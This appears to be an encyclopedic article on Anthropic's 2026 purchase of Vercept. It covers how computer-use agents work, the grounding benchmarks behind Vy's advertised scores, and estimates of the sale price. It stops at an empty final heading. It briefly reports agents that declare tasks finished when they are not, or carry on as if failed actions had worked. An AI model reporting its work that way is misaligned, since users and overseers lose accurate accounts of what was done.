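# Anthropic's purchase of Vercept, the maker of a computer-use agent

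## The purchase and what computer use means

On 25 February 2026, Anthropic announced that it had bought Vercept, a small Seattle startup whose software operated a computer on its user's behalf. Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to improve the ability of its model Claude to work "inside live applications, the way a person at a keyboard would". Three of Vercept's co-founders, Kiana Ehsani, Luca Weihs and Ross Girshick, joined Anthropic with their team. Vercept's desktop application, Vy, was due to shut down on 25 March, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic acquires computer-use AI startup Vercept*.

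Anthropic is a San Francisco AI company that makes Claude, a family of large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Researchers from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, started Vercept in 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic acquires AI startup Vercept to enhance Claude's computer use features* (2026). Vercept's computer-use agent, Vy, took instructions in plain language and recognised the buttons and fields on a screen much as a person does, according to GeekWire's *Anthropic acquires Vercept in early exit*.

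Anthropic wanted to improve computer use, an AI model's ability to operate ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard, as a person would. A system that does this is one kind of agent, an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions and checks the result as it goes. For example, an agent with computer use can open an expenses form and fill it in, rather than just explaining how to do so, as a chatbot would.

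Anthropic first released computer use on 22 October 2024 as a public test version for software developers (*Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku*, 2024). It later extended the feature to paying subscribers of Claude Code, its programming product, and Claude Cowork, its product for office tasks, at first only on Apple computers, according to Engadget's *Claude Code and Cowork can now use your computer*.

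### The loop of screenshots and actions

The model takes in text and images and produces text, so it can't operate a computer directly and needs a second program to connect it to one. *Computer use tool*, Anthropic's current guide for developers, explains how the model and that program work together.

The program first sends Claude the user's goal and a list of 17 permitted actions, including taking a screenshot, clicking at a point, typing, pressing a key, scrolling and zooming in on part of the screen. Claude replies with the action it wants, such as a left click at (512, 742), which is 512 pixels from the left edge of the screenshot and 742 from the top. The program performs the click and reports back. If Claude asked for a screenshot, the program sends a picture of the current screen, which Claude uses to choose the next action. The loop ends when Claude answers in text without requesting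 an action, or when the program reaches a maximum number of rounds, which the developer sets to limit the cost if the agent fails to finish.

Take a small task. A user has a web page of town statistics open, with a spreadsheet behind it, and asks Claude to put the town's 2025 population into cell B2. The run might go like this:

1. Claude asks for a screenshot. The picture shows the top of the web page, and the table of figures is out of view.
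2. Claude asks the program to scroll down and take another screenshot. The table appears, in digits too small to read with confidence.
3. Claude zooms in on the rectangle around the table. The program returns that region at full resolution, and the figure is 48,215.
4. Claude presses Alt+Tab to bring the spreadsheet forward, takes a screenshot and looks for column B and row 2.
5. Claude sends four actions together: click at (230, 310), type 48215, press Return, take a screenshot.
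6. The new picture shows 48,215 in cell B2. Claude replies that the figure is in place, and the loop stops.

Moving one number took four screenshots. Anthropic estimates that each screenshot uses 1,000 to 1,800 tokens, the small units in which AI companies measure and bill a model's input. The screenshots alone would therefore total 4,000 to 7,200 tokens.

The four actions in step 5 form what Anthropic calls a batch. Batches save time because the program does not have to go back to the model after every keystroke, but Claude cannot see the screen while a batch runs. The program must run the actions in order and stop if one fails, since typed text goes wherever the previous click put the cursor. This rule does not catch a click on the wrong cell, because the computer performed the click successfully. *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) advises against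 batches wherever a missed first action would call for a new plan.

Step 5 also conceals some arithmetic. Claude accepts images only up to a certain size, so the program often has to shrink the screenshot and then convert Claude's coordinates back. In the developer guide's sample code, the shrinking factor for a screen of width W and height H, with longer side L, is

s = min(1, 1568 / L, √(1,150,000 / (W × H))).

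For a laptop screen of 1512 by 982 pixels, s is about 0.88. Claude therefore receives an image of roughly 1330 by 864 pixels, and the program must divide Claude's coordinates by 0.88 before it clicks. The point (230, 310) becomes (261, 352). Without the division, the program would click 31 pixels too far left and 42 pixels too high, which in a spreadsheet is a different cell. Anthropic says such mismatches are the main cause of inaccurate clicks at high resolutions. A missed click may therefore be the fault of the software around the model.

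### Three routes into software

Going through the screen is the most roundabout of the three ways in which an agent can reach a piece of software.

The most direct route is a programming interface, or API, a set of commands that a software maker publishes so that other programs can use its product. Anthropic uses the word "connector" for a ready-made link of this kind between Claude and a service such as Slack. *API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025), a paper by seven Microsoft researchers, illustrates the difference between using an API and using the screen with a calendar. Through the API, an agent creates a meeting with one command containing the title and the time. Through the screen, it has to open the calendar, find the day, fill in several fields and click to save. The single command is quicker and less likely to go wrong, and the maker of the service can control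 access to each command separately. But an agent using the API cannot use a feature for which the maker has not provided a command. This happens often with mobile apps, whose makers prefer to limit access by outside programs.

The second route is to read the underlying structure of what is on the screen. A web page consists of HTML, a nested description of its headings, links and fields. Browsers and operating systems also produce an accessibility tree. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark for agents, describes this tree as a model of the on-screen content, made for assistive technologies, with an entry for each element. With the tool described in Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, Claude can read a page as a short list (link "Getting started", button "Search") in which every item has a reference number. It can then ask for a click on item 4, and the click still works if an advertisement loads and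 pushes that item down the page. Reading the list often uses fewer tokens than a screenshot.

This route depends on the page having a complete structure, and many pages don't. Some web applications, including some online spreadsheets, draw their contents as a single image, so the tree may have no entry for an individual cell. Remote desktop windows and embedded video have the same problem. References also expire when the page changes. The survey *Efficient GUI Agents* (2026) describes these trees as compact but often incomplete, noisy or inconsistent with what the user sees.

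The remaining option is for the agent to work from the pixels on the screen. It needs only a picture of the screen and control of the mouse and keyboard, so it can use a twenty-year-old accounts program or a company's internal dashboard without help from the software's maker. But each task becomes a long chain of small steps, any of which can fail. If each step succeeds 98% of the time and the agent never repairs a mistake, a 20-step task succeeds about 67% of the time (0.98 to the power of 20). Redesigned menus and unexpected pop-up windows lower the odds further.

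An agent that relies on screenshots also misses whatever they don't show. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*, written for the 2024 release, compared Claude's view to a flipbook, because Claude misses a notification that appears and disappears between two screenshots. It can also miss some drop-down menus, because the operating system draws them outside the image that the browser supplies. Anthropic's current list of limitations includes spreadsheets. The company recommends finer mouse controls for selecting individual cells and warns that complex operations may still take several attempts.

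In Anthropic's Cowork, Claude tries a connector first, then a browser, and uses the screen only when neither will work, according to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*. Fetching Slack messages through the connector takes seconds, while finding them on the screen takes much longer and goes wrong more often. Vercept's technology used the screen, working from screenshots without an API, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic acquires Vercept to give Claude sharper eyes*. The practical value of the purchase therefore depends a good deal on how much work people do in software that has no connector and no page Claude can read in a browser.

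Connectors help only if the model uses them properly. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) reports a test on 309 tasks in which agents could either operate the screen or call text-based tools. With the tools, a model that reasons before acting scored 4.0 percentage points higher, while a model without that step scored 5.9 points lower because it often ignored the tools, got their names wrong or reported the task as finished when it was not.

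### Perception, grounding, planning and recovery

The spreadsheet task can fail in several ways. Claude might read 48,215 as 43,215, which is an error of perception. It might mean to click cell B2 but click B3, which is an error of grounding. Grounding means finding the exact place on a screenshot that an instruction such as "click Save" refers to. Claude might also read and click correctly but copy the figure for the wrong year, 2024, which is an error of planning. Recovery is the ability to notice and correct any of these mistakes.

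A model that is better at one of these abilities can be worse at another. In Anthropic's internal tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 clicked more precisely than Claude Opus 4.6, but Opus was better at reasoning.

Computer-use agents often fail because of bad decisions. *CUADebug* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 204 failed attempts at OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in real desktop software. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that predates the purchase, made 144 of those attempts. Two people independently looked for the earliest mistake in each run and agreed on its broad category 94.6% of the time before discussing it. In 110 runs (54%), the earliest mistake was choosing the wrong plan, losing track of the plan or failing to correct it. Most of the other failures began with misreadings, missed clicks or faults in the test environment.

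*CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 619 failures by six agents on longer tasks that ran across several applications. Planning and perception errors, counted together, made up 57.3% of the original mistakes, and stopping at the wrong moment made up 23.5%. Only 19.1% were execution errors, such as a wrong click. Some of the agents could also type commands in a text window instead of clicking, so the last figure probably understates how much trouble clicking causes for an agent confined to the screen.

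This need not conflict with Anthropic's remark that most computer use actions are perceptual and mechanical. A run can contain fifty accurate, routine clicks and one wrong decision that spoils the result.

Recovery is the weakest of the four. In half of the failures that Hu and colleagues studied, the mistake became apparent only after 17 steps or more, by which time the agent had built further work on top of it. The researchers then put each agent back into its own failed runs, at points up to 25 steps after the mistake, without mentioning that anything was wrong. No agent noticed the problem in more than 44.0% of cases from any starting point, and none completed the task, given three tries, in more than 25.5%. Skill at the tasks did not reliably predict skill at noticing errors. Kimi-K3, a Chinese model, completed 66.9% of a related set of tasks from a clean start but noticed at most 18.5%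 of its own errors. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) similarly concludes that current agents lack both the tendency and the ability to recover unaided. In its developer guide, Anthropic also says that Claude sometimes carries on as if an action had worked, and suggests telling it to take a screenshot after every step and judge whether the step succeeded.

The distinction affects how to read any score in this field. ScreenSpot, a family of benchmarks, tests only grounding, which is whether a model given a screenshot and an instruction clicks the right element. OSWorld tests whether the model completes the whole task correctly. GeekWire noted that the results Vercept published for its own model were grounding scores. A model that always clicks the right element could still copy the wrong year's figure into the right cell.

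## What Vercept's agent Vy did and how well it was tested

Vercept released Vy for Mac on 30 April 2025, according to *Vy by Vercept launches* on Product Hunt, a website where startups present new products. Users could give Vy requests in plain language or teach it by demonstration. Vy recorded a person doing a task across several programs or websites and later repeated it on command, GeekWire reported in 2025. In December 2025 Vercept released a rebuilt version that worked on both Windows and Mac, according to GeekWire's profile of Kiana Ehsani, the company's chief executive. That version launched on Product Hunt on 7 January 2026, seven weeks before Anthropic announced the purchase.

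Vy mostly did routine office work, such as entering data, organising invoices and producing video. Together AI, a cloud company that ran Vercept's model on its servers, gave more specific examples in a customer story. Finance teams used Vy to match invoices from Amazon and Facebook Ads against their company's own records. Software developers used it to set up their programming environments. Some people with disabilities connected speech-to-text software to Vy to control their computers by voice.

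Businesses had long automated this sort of work with robotic process automation, software from companies such as UiPath that mimics human actions. Ehsani told GeekWire that Vy was "fundamentally different" because nobody had to hard-code the interactions or build a connector first.

In a January 2026 note on Product Hunt's *Vy by Vercept*, Ehsani wrote that Vy suited tasks a person could explain in a paragraph and finish in a few minutes, using a small number of familiar programs. She said it did badly on very long unsupervised runs, creative work that needed pixel-level precision, and some custom interfaces that change a lot during use. The user could watch every step, pause Vy, take over the mouse, and save a successful run for reuse. Ehsani also wrote that when Vy failed, it usually failed visibly. That would be useful, since a stuck window does less harm than a wrong figure in the accounts,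 but she gave no counts to support the claim.

### Where Vy ran

Press accounts of the sale differ on where Vy worked. TechCrunch, as excerpted by the news aggregator Briefly, described a cloud agent that could operate a remote MacBook. The Decoder wrote that Vercept's AI worked directly on the user's machine.

Vercept's own material supports The Decoder's account. The April 2025 launch text, signed by co-founder Matt Deitke and preserved on hunted.space's *Vy by Vercept*, describes Vy as a native Mac app that runs on the user's machine with the user's own software and accounts. Vercept's setup guide, *Installing Mac App*, tells new users to grant Vy the Accessibility permission, which lets a program control other programs, and the Screen Recording permission, which lets it capture the screen. An agent that worked only on a remote computer would not need these permissions on the user's Mac.

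The model behind the app, however, ran elsewhere. Co-founder Luca Weihs said in Together AI's customer story that Together had helped Vercept deploy VyUI, the model that read the screen and decided where to act, and the story describes servers in several regions of the United States. Most likely, then, the app on the Mac captured the screen and performed the clicks, while VyUI chose where to click from a data centre. The user's MacBook is a remote computer relative to that data centre, which may be all that TechCrunch meant by its phrase. Vercept could also have run a separate version on hosted Macs, but its launch texts of April 2025 and January 2026 both describe a desktop app.

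A product listing on G2, a software review site, claims that Vy kept data private because it did not rely on cloud processing. This seems to conflict with Weihs's account, in which the model ran on Together's servers. To choose a click, the model would have needed the app to send it a picture of the screen, including any invoices or messages open at the time.

### The founders' earlier research

Anthropic said Vercept was founded on the belief that AI can't be useful for complex tasks until someone solves "hard perception and interaction problems". Vercept's founders had worked on both kinds of problem at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and elsewhere.

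Ross Girshick is known for object detection, in which a program finds the things in a photograph and draws a box around each. Finding the Save button in a screenshot is a similar problem. The main difference is that a classic detector looks for a fixed list of categories, such as dogs and bicycles, while a computer-use model has to find whatever the instruction describes.

Ehsani led Ai2's work on robotics and embodied AI, which trains agents to see their surroundings and act in them. She told GeekWire that the slow pace of hardware development had frustrated her, so she turned to virtual robots that take actions for a user. Deitke also described computer use as robotics without many of the difficulties of the physical world. Robots and screen agents both observe, act and observe again in a loop, but a screen agent has no physical objects to drop, and a developer can reset its desktop in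 seconds.

Weihs worked on agents and reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and receives a reward when the result is good. The method suits computer use because a recording of someone doing a task perfectly doesn't show how to recover when something goes wrong. Amazon made a related argument when it introduced its browser agent, Nova Act, saying that reliable agents would need reinforcement learning in many environments as well as simple demonstrations.

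The closest link is Deitke's work at Ai2, where he led the development of Molmo, a family of models that take in images and text. Ai2 trained these models to point. When asked how many mugs are on a table, most image models answer with a number, but Molmo can also give the coordinates of each mug. Grounding needs the same kind of output. If the picture is a screenshot and the request is "point to the Save button", the answer is a pair of coordinates where a program can click. Pointing on a screen requires more precision than pointing in a photograph, because a target such as a spreadsheet cell may be only twenty pixels high.

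VyUI plausibly drew on Molmo, since the two projects shared people and worked on the same problem, but any direct descent is an inference. Neither GeekWire nor Together AI says that VyUI grew out of Molmo, and Deitke's launch text describes VyUI only as a new type of model that Vercept had developed.

### What the published scores measured

Together AI's story gives three scores for VyUI, each beside a lower one for "OpenAI". It describes Vy as a Mac application, so the scores predate the December 2025 rebuild. Ehsani told GeekWire that Vercept's benchmark results had improved drastically with that rebuild, but the article gave no new figures.

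Two of the three scores come from versions of ScreenSpot, a test that *SeeClick* (2024) introduced. Its makers collected more than 600 screenshots from phones, desktop computers and websites. Annotators wrote short instructions for them and drew a box around the element each instruction referred to. *GUI-Actor* (2025) counts 1,272 instructions and gives "the new project button" as a typical one. The model replies with a point (x, y). If the box runs from x₁ to x₂ across and from y₁ to y₂ down, the answer counts as correct when

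x₁ ≤ x ≤ x₂ and y₁ ≤ y ≤ y₂.

The score is the share of correct answers. A click counts as correct only if it lands on the button, with no partial credit for missing by a pixel and no penalty for landing at the edge.

ScreenSpot v2 keeps the same design but corrects wrong boxes and ambiguous instructions, so some misses on the first version were due to faults in the test. VyUI scored 92% on the first version and 94.7% on the second. The score of UI-TARS-7B, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, rose by a similar amount, from 89.5% to 91.6%.

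The third score comes from GroundUI Web, the website portion of the GroundUI test. According to LLM Stats' *GroundUI-1K*, the test gives a model a screenshot and a one-step instruction, and the model predicts where on the screenshot to act.

The label "OpenAI" seems to cover two very different models. ByteDance Seed's *UI-TARS-72B-SFT* reports 18.3% on the first ScreenSpot for GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that OpenAI did not build for clicking. ByteDance's *UI-TARS-1.5-7B* reports 87.9% on ScreenSpot v2 for Computer-Using Agent (CUA), the specialised model behind OpenAI's Operator. Amazon measured 82.3% for CUA on GroundUI Web. All three scores match those in Together AI's story to the decimal, so Vercept most likely took them from these companies' tables or from a common source.

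| Test | VyUI | "OpenAI" figure | OpenAI model with that score | Another strong model in the same comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot v1 | 92% | 18.3% | GPT-4o (general) | UI-TARS-7B, 89.5% |
| ScreenSpot v2 | 94.7% | 87.9% | CUA (computer use) | UI-TARS-1.5, 94.2% |
| GroundUI Web | 84.8% | 82.3% | CUA (computer use) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 82.5% |

Together AI advertised "5x better performance than OpenAI", which is VyUI's 92% divided by GPT-4o's 18.3%. The comparison is poor because the ByteDance table that lists GPT-4o at 18.3% also lists Anthropic's computer-use model at 83.0% and Google's Project Mariner at 84.0%. GPT-4o itself reached 81.4% when researchers added a separate grounding model to do the pointing. VyUI leads the best specialised model in that table by 2.5 points, compared with 73.7 points over GPT-4o alone.

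The comparison on ScreenSpot v2 is fairer because both models were specialists. VyUI hit 94.7% of the targets and OpenAI's CUA hit 87.9%, so CUA missed more than twice as many. But OpenAI's score depends heavily on who did the testing. *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis* (Xie, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports only 70.5% for OpenAI's Operator on the same test. Operator hit at least 90% of text targets on desktops and websites but fewer than half of the targets on phone screens. The two scores for OpenAI's system differ by 17.4 points, far more than VyUI's 6.8-point lead. UI-TARS-1.5 trailed VyUI by half a point, or about six of the 1,272 instructions, which is too few to rank the two.

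By then ScreenSpot v2 could do little to separate good models. Xie and colleagues described it as saturated at around 90%, because most of its instructions name a visible element. Microsoft found that the elements in ScreenSpot are disproportionately large compared with those on real desktops, and are mostly text and icons. Real work also involves targets such as sliders, table cells and the gap between two letters.

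A harder version, ScreenSpot-Pro, uses screenshots from 23 professional applications. Its images run up to 5120 by 2880 pixels, while most of those in v2 are below 2560 by 1440, according to *GUI-Libra* (2026). Scores vary more on Pro. In ByteDance's comparison, UI-TARS-1.5 fell from 94.2% on v2 to 61.6% on Pro, Claude 3.7 from 87.6% to 27.7%, and CUA from 87.9% to 23.4%. Together AI's story has no Pro score for VyUI, so its 94.7% could have accompanied either a high or a low score on Pro. Xie and colleagues object that Pro's extreme resolutions rarely occur in ordinary computing. That objection is reasonable for a test of office work, but less so for engineers with large monitors.

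Their own alternative keeps normal screen sizes and makes the instructions harder. It has 564 examples, including requests to place the cursor between two particular letters. UI-TARS-72B, which scored 90.3% on ScreenSpot v2, got 57.1% here and 45.6% on the examples that required fine manipulation. In another 54 examples, the requested item was not on the screen and the correct response was to decline, but UI-TARS-72B and Operator never did. An agent that never declines will click on something even when its plan has gone wrong and nothing on the screen is suitable.

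### From single clicks to whole tasks

Together AI's story says that a task in Vy took more than 200 screen interactions and required 99.999% accuracy, because one wrong click could spoil everything after it. The company did not report that any model had reached that accuracy. Ehsani, quoted in the same story, spoke of 100 interactions per task.

The 99.999% reflects how errors compound over a long task. If each interaction succeeds with probability p, mistakes are independent and the agent never repairs one, a task of n interactions succeeds with probability pⁿ. For 200 interactions:

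- at 99% accuracy, 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13, so 13% of tasks succeed;
- at 99.9%, 82% succeed;
- at 99.999%, 99.8% succeed, and about one task in 500 fails.

If VyUI's ScreenSpot v2 score of 94.7% is used as the success rate per interaction, the same formula gives a success rate of about one task in 54,000. Vy had regular users, including finance teams, so at least one of the assumptions must be badly wrong.

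One doubtful assumption is that the benchmark score applies to every interaction. Many of the 200 interactions are scrolls or keystrokes, which need no aim, and many of the clicks land on large, familiar buttons. The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful. At a 1% error rate, 100 tasks of 200 interactions each would contain 200 errors. If the errors fall at random, about 13 tasks have none. If they all fall in ten tasks that use one program whose icons the model cannot read, the other 90 tasks succeed, even though the average accuracy per interaction is the same.

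The assumption that agents never repair a mistake matters most. An agent that takes a fresh screenshot may see that the wrong menu has opened, close it and try again. Let r be the share of mistakes that the agent notices and repairs. The chance of finishing becomes

(1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))ⁿ.

An agent that clicks with 99% accuracy finishes 13% of 200-step tasks if it repairs none of its mistakes, 37% if it repairs half, and 82% if it repairs nine in ten. An agent that clicks with 99.9% accuracy and repairs nothing also finishes 82%, so better recovery can raise the completion rate as much as better accuracy.

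It is uncertain how often agents will correct their own mistakes. When Hu and colleagues put agents back into runs that had gone wrong, none completed the task more than about a quarter of the time. With r at one quarter, the formula gives only 22%. That is probably too low as a general estimate, because the researchers chose runs in which agents had already failed to recover, which excluded the mistakes that agents routinely correct.

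Even a perfect value for p would not measure the agent's decisions between clicks. Hugging Face's *ScreenSuite*, a collection of 13 benchmarks, tests perception and grounding separately from multi-step tasks. *ScreenSuite* notes that the multi-step tests are especially hard to run because they need virtual machines in which the agent can open programs and change files. ScreenSpot needs only a set of pictures, which may partly explain why small companies such as Vercept advertised grounding scores.

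An experiment by Xie and colleagues shows that the two kinds of score are only loosely connected. In their agent, a general language model planned each step and wrote it as a short instruction, and their own grounding model, JEDI-7B, turned the instruction into a click. On OSWorld, the benchmark of whole desktop tasks, the agent completed 27% of tasks when the planner was GPT-4o and 51% when it was o3, a stronger reasoning model from OpenAI. JEDI-7B was the same in both cases, so its score of 91.7% on ScreenSpot v2 could not by itself predict how many tasks the agent would complete.

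The experiment is also good evidence that grounding matters. Without JEDI-7B, o3 completed 23% of the tasks, so adding a model that accurately locates items on the screen more than doubled its success. This is the best argument for Vercept's approach, because it shows that some strong planners in 2025 were poor at locating where to click. Deitke's launch text describes a similar division of labour, in which Vercept's model handles the interaction and works alongside "frontier reasoning agents". If those agents came from larger companies, as the phrase suggests, then Vy's success on a whole task depended partly on a planner that Vercept had not built and that the VyUI scores did not cover.

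A finished agent can score higher than another at pointing and still complete fewer tasks. The smaller UI-TARS-7B beat UI-TARS-72B on ScreenSpot v2, 91.6% to 90.3%, but in the matching versions that ByteDance Seed tested, the 7B model completed slightly fewer OSWorld tasks. Claude 3.7 beat CUA on ScreenSpot-Pro but lost to it on OSWorld, 28% to 36.4%. After Nova Act reached high scores in Amazon's own tests on ScreenSpot and GroundUI Web, Amazon improved its reasoning so that the agent could cope with changed websites and recover from mistakes, according to Amazon's *Useful, reliable agents from prototype to production*.

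### What users reported

Vy has no published task completion rate, so users' accounts are the closest thing to evidence of how it performed in real work, and there are very few. On Product Hunt, it averages 4.6 stars from five reviews. One more review, at one star, would have lowered that to 4.0. The site also attracts people who enjoy trying new software, who may tolerate more faults than an accounts department would.

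Most of the praise was for how well Vy understood the screen. Prathmesh Bhatt, an engineer, preferred its visual approach to that of agents that read a web page's underlying structure, and found the model light and accurate. Azin Asgarian thought Vy was drastically better than the alternatives, especially on longer tasks, but wanted it to capture mouse movements and keyboard shortcuts, presumably when it recorded a demonstration. A Product Hunt commenter who had used Vy for more than six months tried Claude's computer use and other agents but kept returning to Vy, and left it to do tedious jobs overnight. On the same page, Ehsani advised against similar long, unsupervised runs.

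Users often complained that Vy was slow. Bhatt wanted it to think and click faster, and Arun Chintam found that it took considerable time to interpret the screen. The slowness most likely came from the time the models took to read each screen and choose an action. Ehsani had told Together AI that even a delay of 0.005 seconds mattered because Vy would repeat it 100 times in a task, but those delays add up to half a second, too little to explain what users noticed.

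Chintam's review also gives the most detailed account of a failure. He asked Vy to make a LinkedIn banner in Canva, a design program. Vy opened Canva and started the banner, but it had trouble selecting and replacing the text. It would begin to change the name, then jump to the next step and leave the old text blank or half finished. Selecting text inside a design requires fine manipulation, and Xie and colleagues found that every model they tested was worse at fine manipulation than at matching text. Vy also failed to check that the change was complete before moving on, which is a separate fault that ScreenSpot doesn't measure.

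Roman Ledak, who had used Vy for several weeks, expressed full confidence in it in a review. Ledak also warned that Vy sometimes made stupid errors that a person wouldn't make, and advised other users to be careful until it had gone a long time without one.

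## Terms and timetable of the sale

Vercept was less than 15 months old when Anthropic bought it, according to Mintz, the law firm that advised Vercept on the sale. The purchase was announced on 25 February 2026, so Vercept started no earlier than late November 2024. SiliconANGLE reports that it launched in 2024, so the founders most likely set it up in the last weeks of that year.

Vercept raised $16 million in January 2025 in a seed round, a startup's first large sale of shares to outside investors. The company announced itself in February, released Vy at the end of April and disclosed the seed round about a month later, as GeekWire reported at the time.

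### Who invested, and how much

Fifty Years, a San Francisco venture capital firm, led the seed round. Point Nine Capital, another venture firm, also took part, along with AI2 Incubator, a Seattle organisation that began as a unit of the Allen Institute for AI and now helps new companies get started. Several technology executives invested their own money: Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; Jeff Dean, chief scientist of Google DeepMind; Kyle Vogt, who founded the self-driving car company Cruise; and Arash Ferdowsi, a co-founder of Dropbox. Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, co-founded Vercept and was an early investor in it.

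Press accounts disagree about which firm employs the lead investor, Seth Bannon, who later argued publicly with Etzioni over the sale. TechCrunch placed him at AI2 Incubator, while GeekWire described him as the founder of Fifty Years. The Fifty Years website confirms that he belongs to that firm, listing him as a founding partner. TechCrunch probably mixed up two of Vercept's backers.

GeekWire's figure for Vercept's value comes from PitchBook, a company that collects data on private investments. PitchBook put the post-money valuation, which includes the money raised in the round, at $67 million. The investors therefore valued Vercept at $51 million before the round, and their $16 million bought about 24% of the company. Outside investors may have owned more than that in total, because AI2 Incubator, which GeekWire calls Vercept's first institutional backer, may already have held shares.

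When Ehsani announced the sale on LinkedIn, she wrote that Vercept had raised more than $50 million. GeekWire took this to include money beyond the seed round, which would mean at least $34 million of later funding, but gave no date, investor or valuation for it. SiliconANGLE also reported a total of more than $50 million without giving a source, so it may simply be repeating Ehsani's figure.

Madrona, a Seattle venture firm, may have been one of the later investors. In *Vercept Joins Anthropic*, published to mark the sale, Madrona congratulates the founders as people it had backed, but GeekWire's lists of seed investors do not include the firm. Those lists were incomplete, so Madrona could instead have made a small investment in the first round.

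The later investment would have reduced every existing shareholder's percentage. If, for illustration, investors had paid $34 million at a post-money valuation of $200 million, they would have received 17% of the company, and the seed investors' share would have fallen from 24% to about 20%. A lower valuation would have reduced the seed investors' share further.

### How many people moved

Anthropic named the three co-founders who were joining but did not say how many colleagues came with them. GeekWire wrote of "an unspecified number of employees". The Decoder wrote that the founders were joining with their team, which suggests that most of the staff went too.

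The size of that team is uncertain, because published counts range from eight to twenty. In its 2025 article on the seed round, GeekWire reported eight full-time employees but named nine people. The ninth was Etzioni, who probably did not work there full time, since Madrona lists only the other four co-founders as the "initial, full-time founders". In February 2026 GeekWire reported twenty employees, citing LinkedIn.

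Most of the difference is probably growth, since the two counts are about nine months apart and Vercept had raised more money. Co-founder Matt Deitke left for Meta in mid-2025, reducing the original eight to seven, so Vercept hired at least thirteen people if both counts are accurate. But LinkedIn counts everyone whose profile lists the company as a current employer, which can include advisers, interns and people who left without updating their profiles. Between three and about twenty people therefore moved to Anthropic, probably closer to twenty.

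### What the sellers may have received

Anthropic gave no price in its announcement. When GeekWire asked about the deal, Vercept referred the question to Anthropic. *Anthropic Buys and Shuts Down $50M AI Startup Vercept* (Aimuengheuwa, 2026), published the next day, puts $50 million in its headline, but that is roughly what Vercept had raised from investors, not the sale price. The $67 million valuation dates from January 2025, before Vercept had released a product, and is not the sale price either.

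The two companies also did not disclose how much of the payment was in cash and how much in Anthropic shares. Madrona wrote that "in conjunction with this transaction" it had become a small investor in Anthropic. It most likely received Anthropic shares in exchange for its stake in Vercept, though it may have received cash and bought the shares separately as part of the arrangement. When OpenAI bought the startup Statsig in an earlier sale, Madrona said it had chosen to take its entire proceeds in OpenAI stock. Even if Madrona did take shares for Vercept, other shareholders may have received cash.

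The best evidence about the price is a remark by Etzioni. In a telephone interview on the day of the announcement, he told GeekWire that he was pleased to have got "a positive return", though he was disappointed by the sale. This means only that he received more than he had put in. What it implies about the price depends on how the shareholders divided the money.

Venture investors usually buy preferred shares, which carry a liquidation preference. This is a right to be repaid from the proceeds of a sale before the ordinary shareholders, mostly founders and staff, receive anything. In the most common version, each investor can either take back only the original investment or convert the preferred shares into ordinary ones and take a proportional part of the price.

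If Vercept had raised only the seed round, the seed investors would receive either their $16 million back or 23.9% of the sale price, whichever was larger. At a price of $40 million, their share would be worth only about $9.6 million, so they would take the $16 million and leave $24 million for everyone else. The two options are worth the same at $67 million, the original valuation, and the seed investors would make a profit only above that price.

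The later funding raises the bar. Assume that it came to exactly $34 million, that it carried the same kind of preference with the same rank, and that the later investors paid more per share than the seed investors had. The first $50 million of any sale price would then go to investors. Above that, founders and staff would begin to receive money, but the seed investors would still only break even. They would profit from converting only if 24% of what remained after the later investors had taken back their $34 million came to more than $16 million:

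0.239 × (P − 34) > 16, so P > 101.

The threshold of $101 million is the old valuation of $67 million plus the $34 million invested afterwards. The table shows, in millions of dollars, how the money would be divided at four sale prices if the later investors had bought in at a $200 million valuation.

| Sale price | Seed investors (paid in 16) | Later investors (paid in 34) | Founders and staff |
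|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12.8 | 27.2 | 0 |
| 60 | 16 | 34 | 10 |
| 101 | 16 | 34 | 51 |
| 150 | 27.7 | 34 | 88.3 |

Etzioni's remark can fit three of these four rows, because he was both a founder and an investor. Founders usually pay almost nothing for their ordinary shares, so if he meant those, any payment would be a positive return, which on these assumptions requires a price above $50 million. If he meant money he had invested in the seed round, the price must have been above $101 million. If he had invested earlier, at a lower valuation, the threshold would lie between the two. He did not tell GeekWire which holding he meant or how large the return was.

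Anthropic therefore probably paid more than about $50 million, but this estimate depends on terms that Vercept has not published. Some investors negotiate a preference of twice their money. If the later investors did so, the founders would have received nothing until the price passed $84 million. Other investors hold participating shares, which return the original investment and then take a proportional part of the rest. With those, the seed investors would have made a profit at any price above $50 million. Sellers can also agree to set the preferences aside. Investors sometimes give founders part of a low price because a buyer who mainly wants the founders may abandon the deal if they would get nothing.

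The lower bound is also a poor guide to what the purchase cost Anthropic, since the buyer of a whole company normally gets its cash too. Ehsani wrote that Vercept had a "comfortable runway", meaning enough money to keep operating for a good while. If twenty employees had each cost $1 million a year, including computing, for 14 months, Vercept would have spent about $23 million of its $50 million and had about $27 million left. A purchase price of $50 million would then have meant a net cost of about $23 million. Vercept could have had much less left if it spent heavily on computing.

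Anthropic may have spent a good deal beyond the sale price. Buyers of small companies often give the people who join them new shares and bonuses that depend on their staying for several years. Vercept's outside investors would have had no claim on such payments, so their return could have been small even if the total cost to Anthropic was large.

If Etzioni received Anthropic shares, his return was partly an estimate. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October to begin selling shares to the public, states that the company's ordinary shares had no public market before that offering. A Vercept shareholder who accepted them in February therefore had no exchange price to value them by.

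None of these sums was large for Anthropic. On 12 February 2026, thirteen days before it announced the purchase, Anthropic announced that it had raised $30 billion at a post-money valuation of $380 billion. Vercept had raised about one six-hundredth of that amount in total. If Anthropic had paid $101 million entirely in shares, it would have given up about one share in every 3,800. It could easily have paid several times as much, so its finances don't help to establish a maximum price.

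### What customers were told

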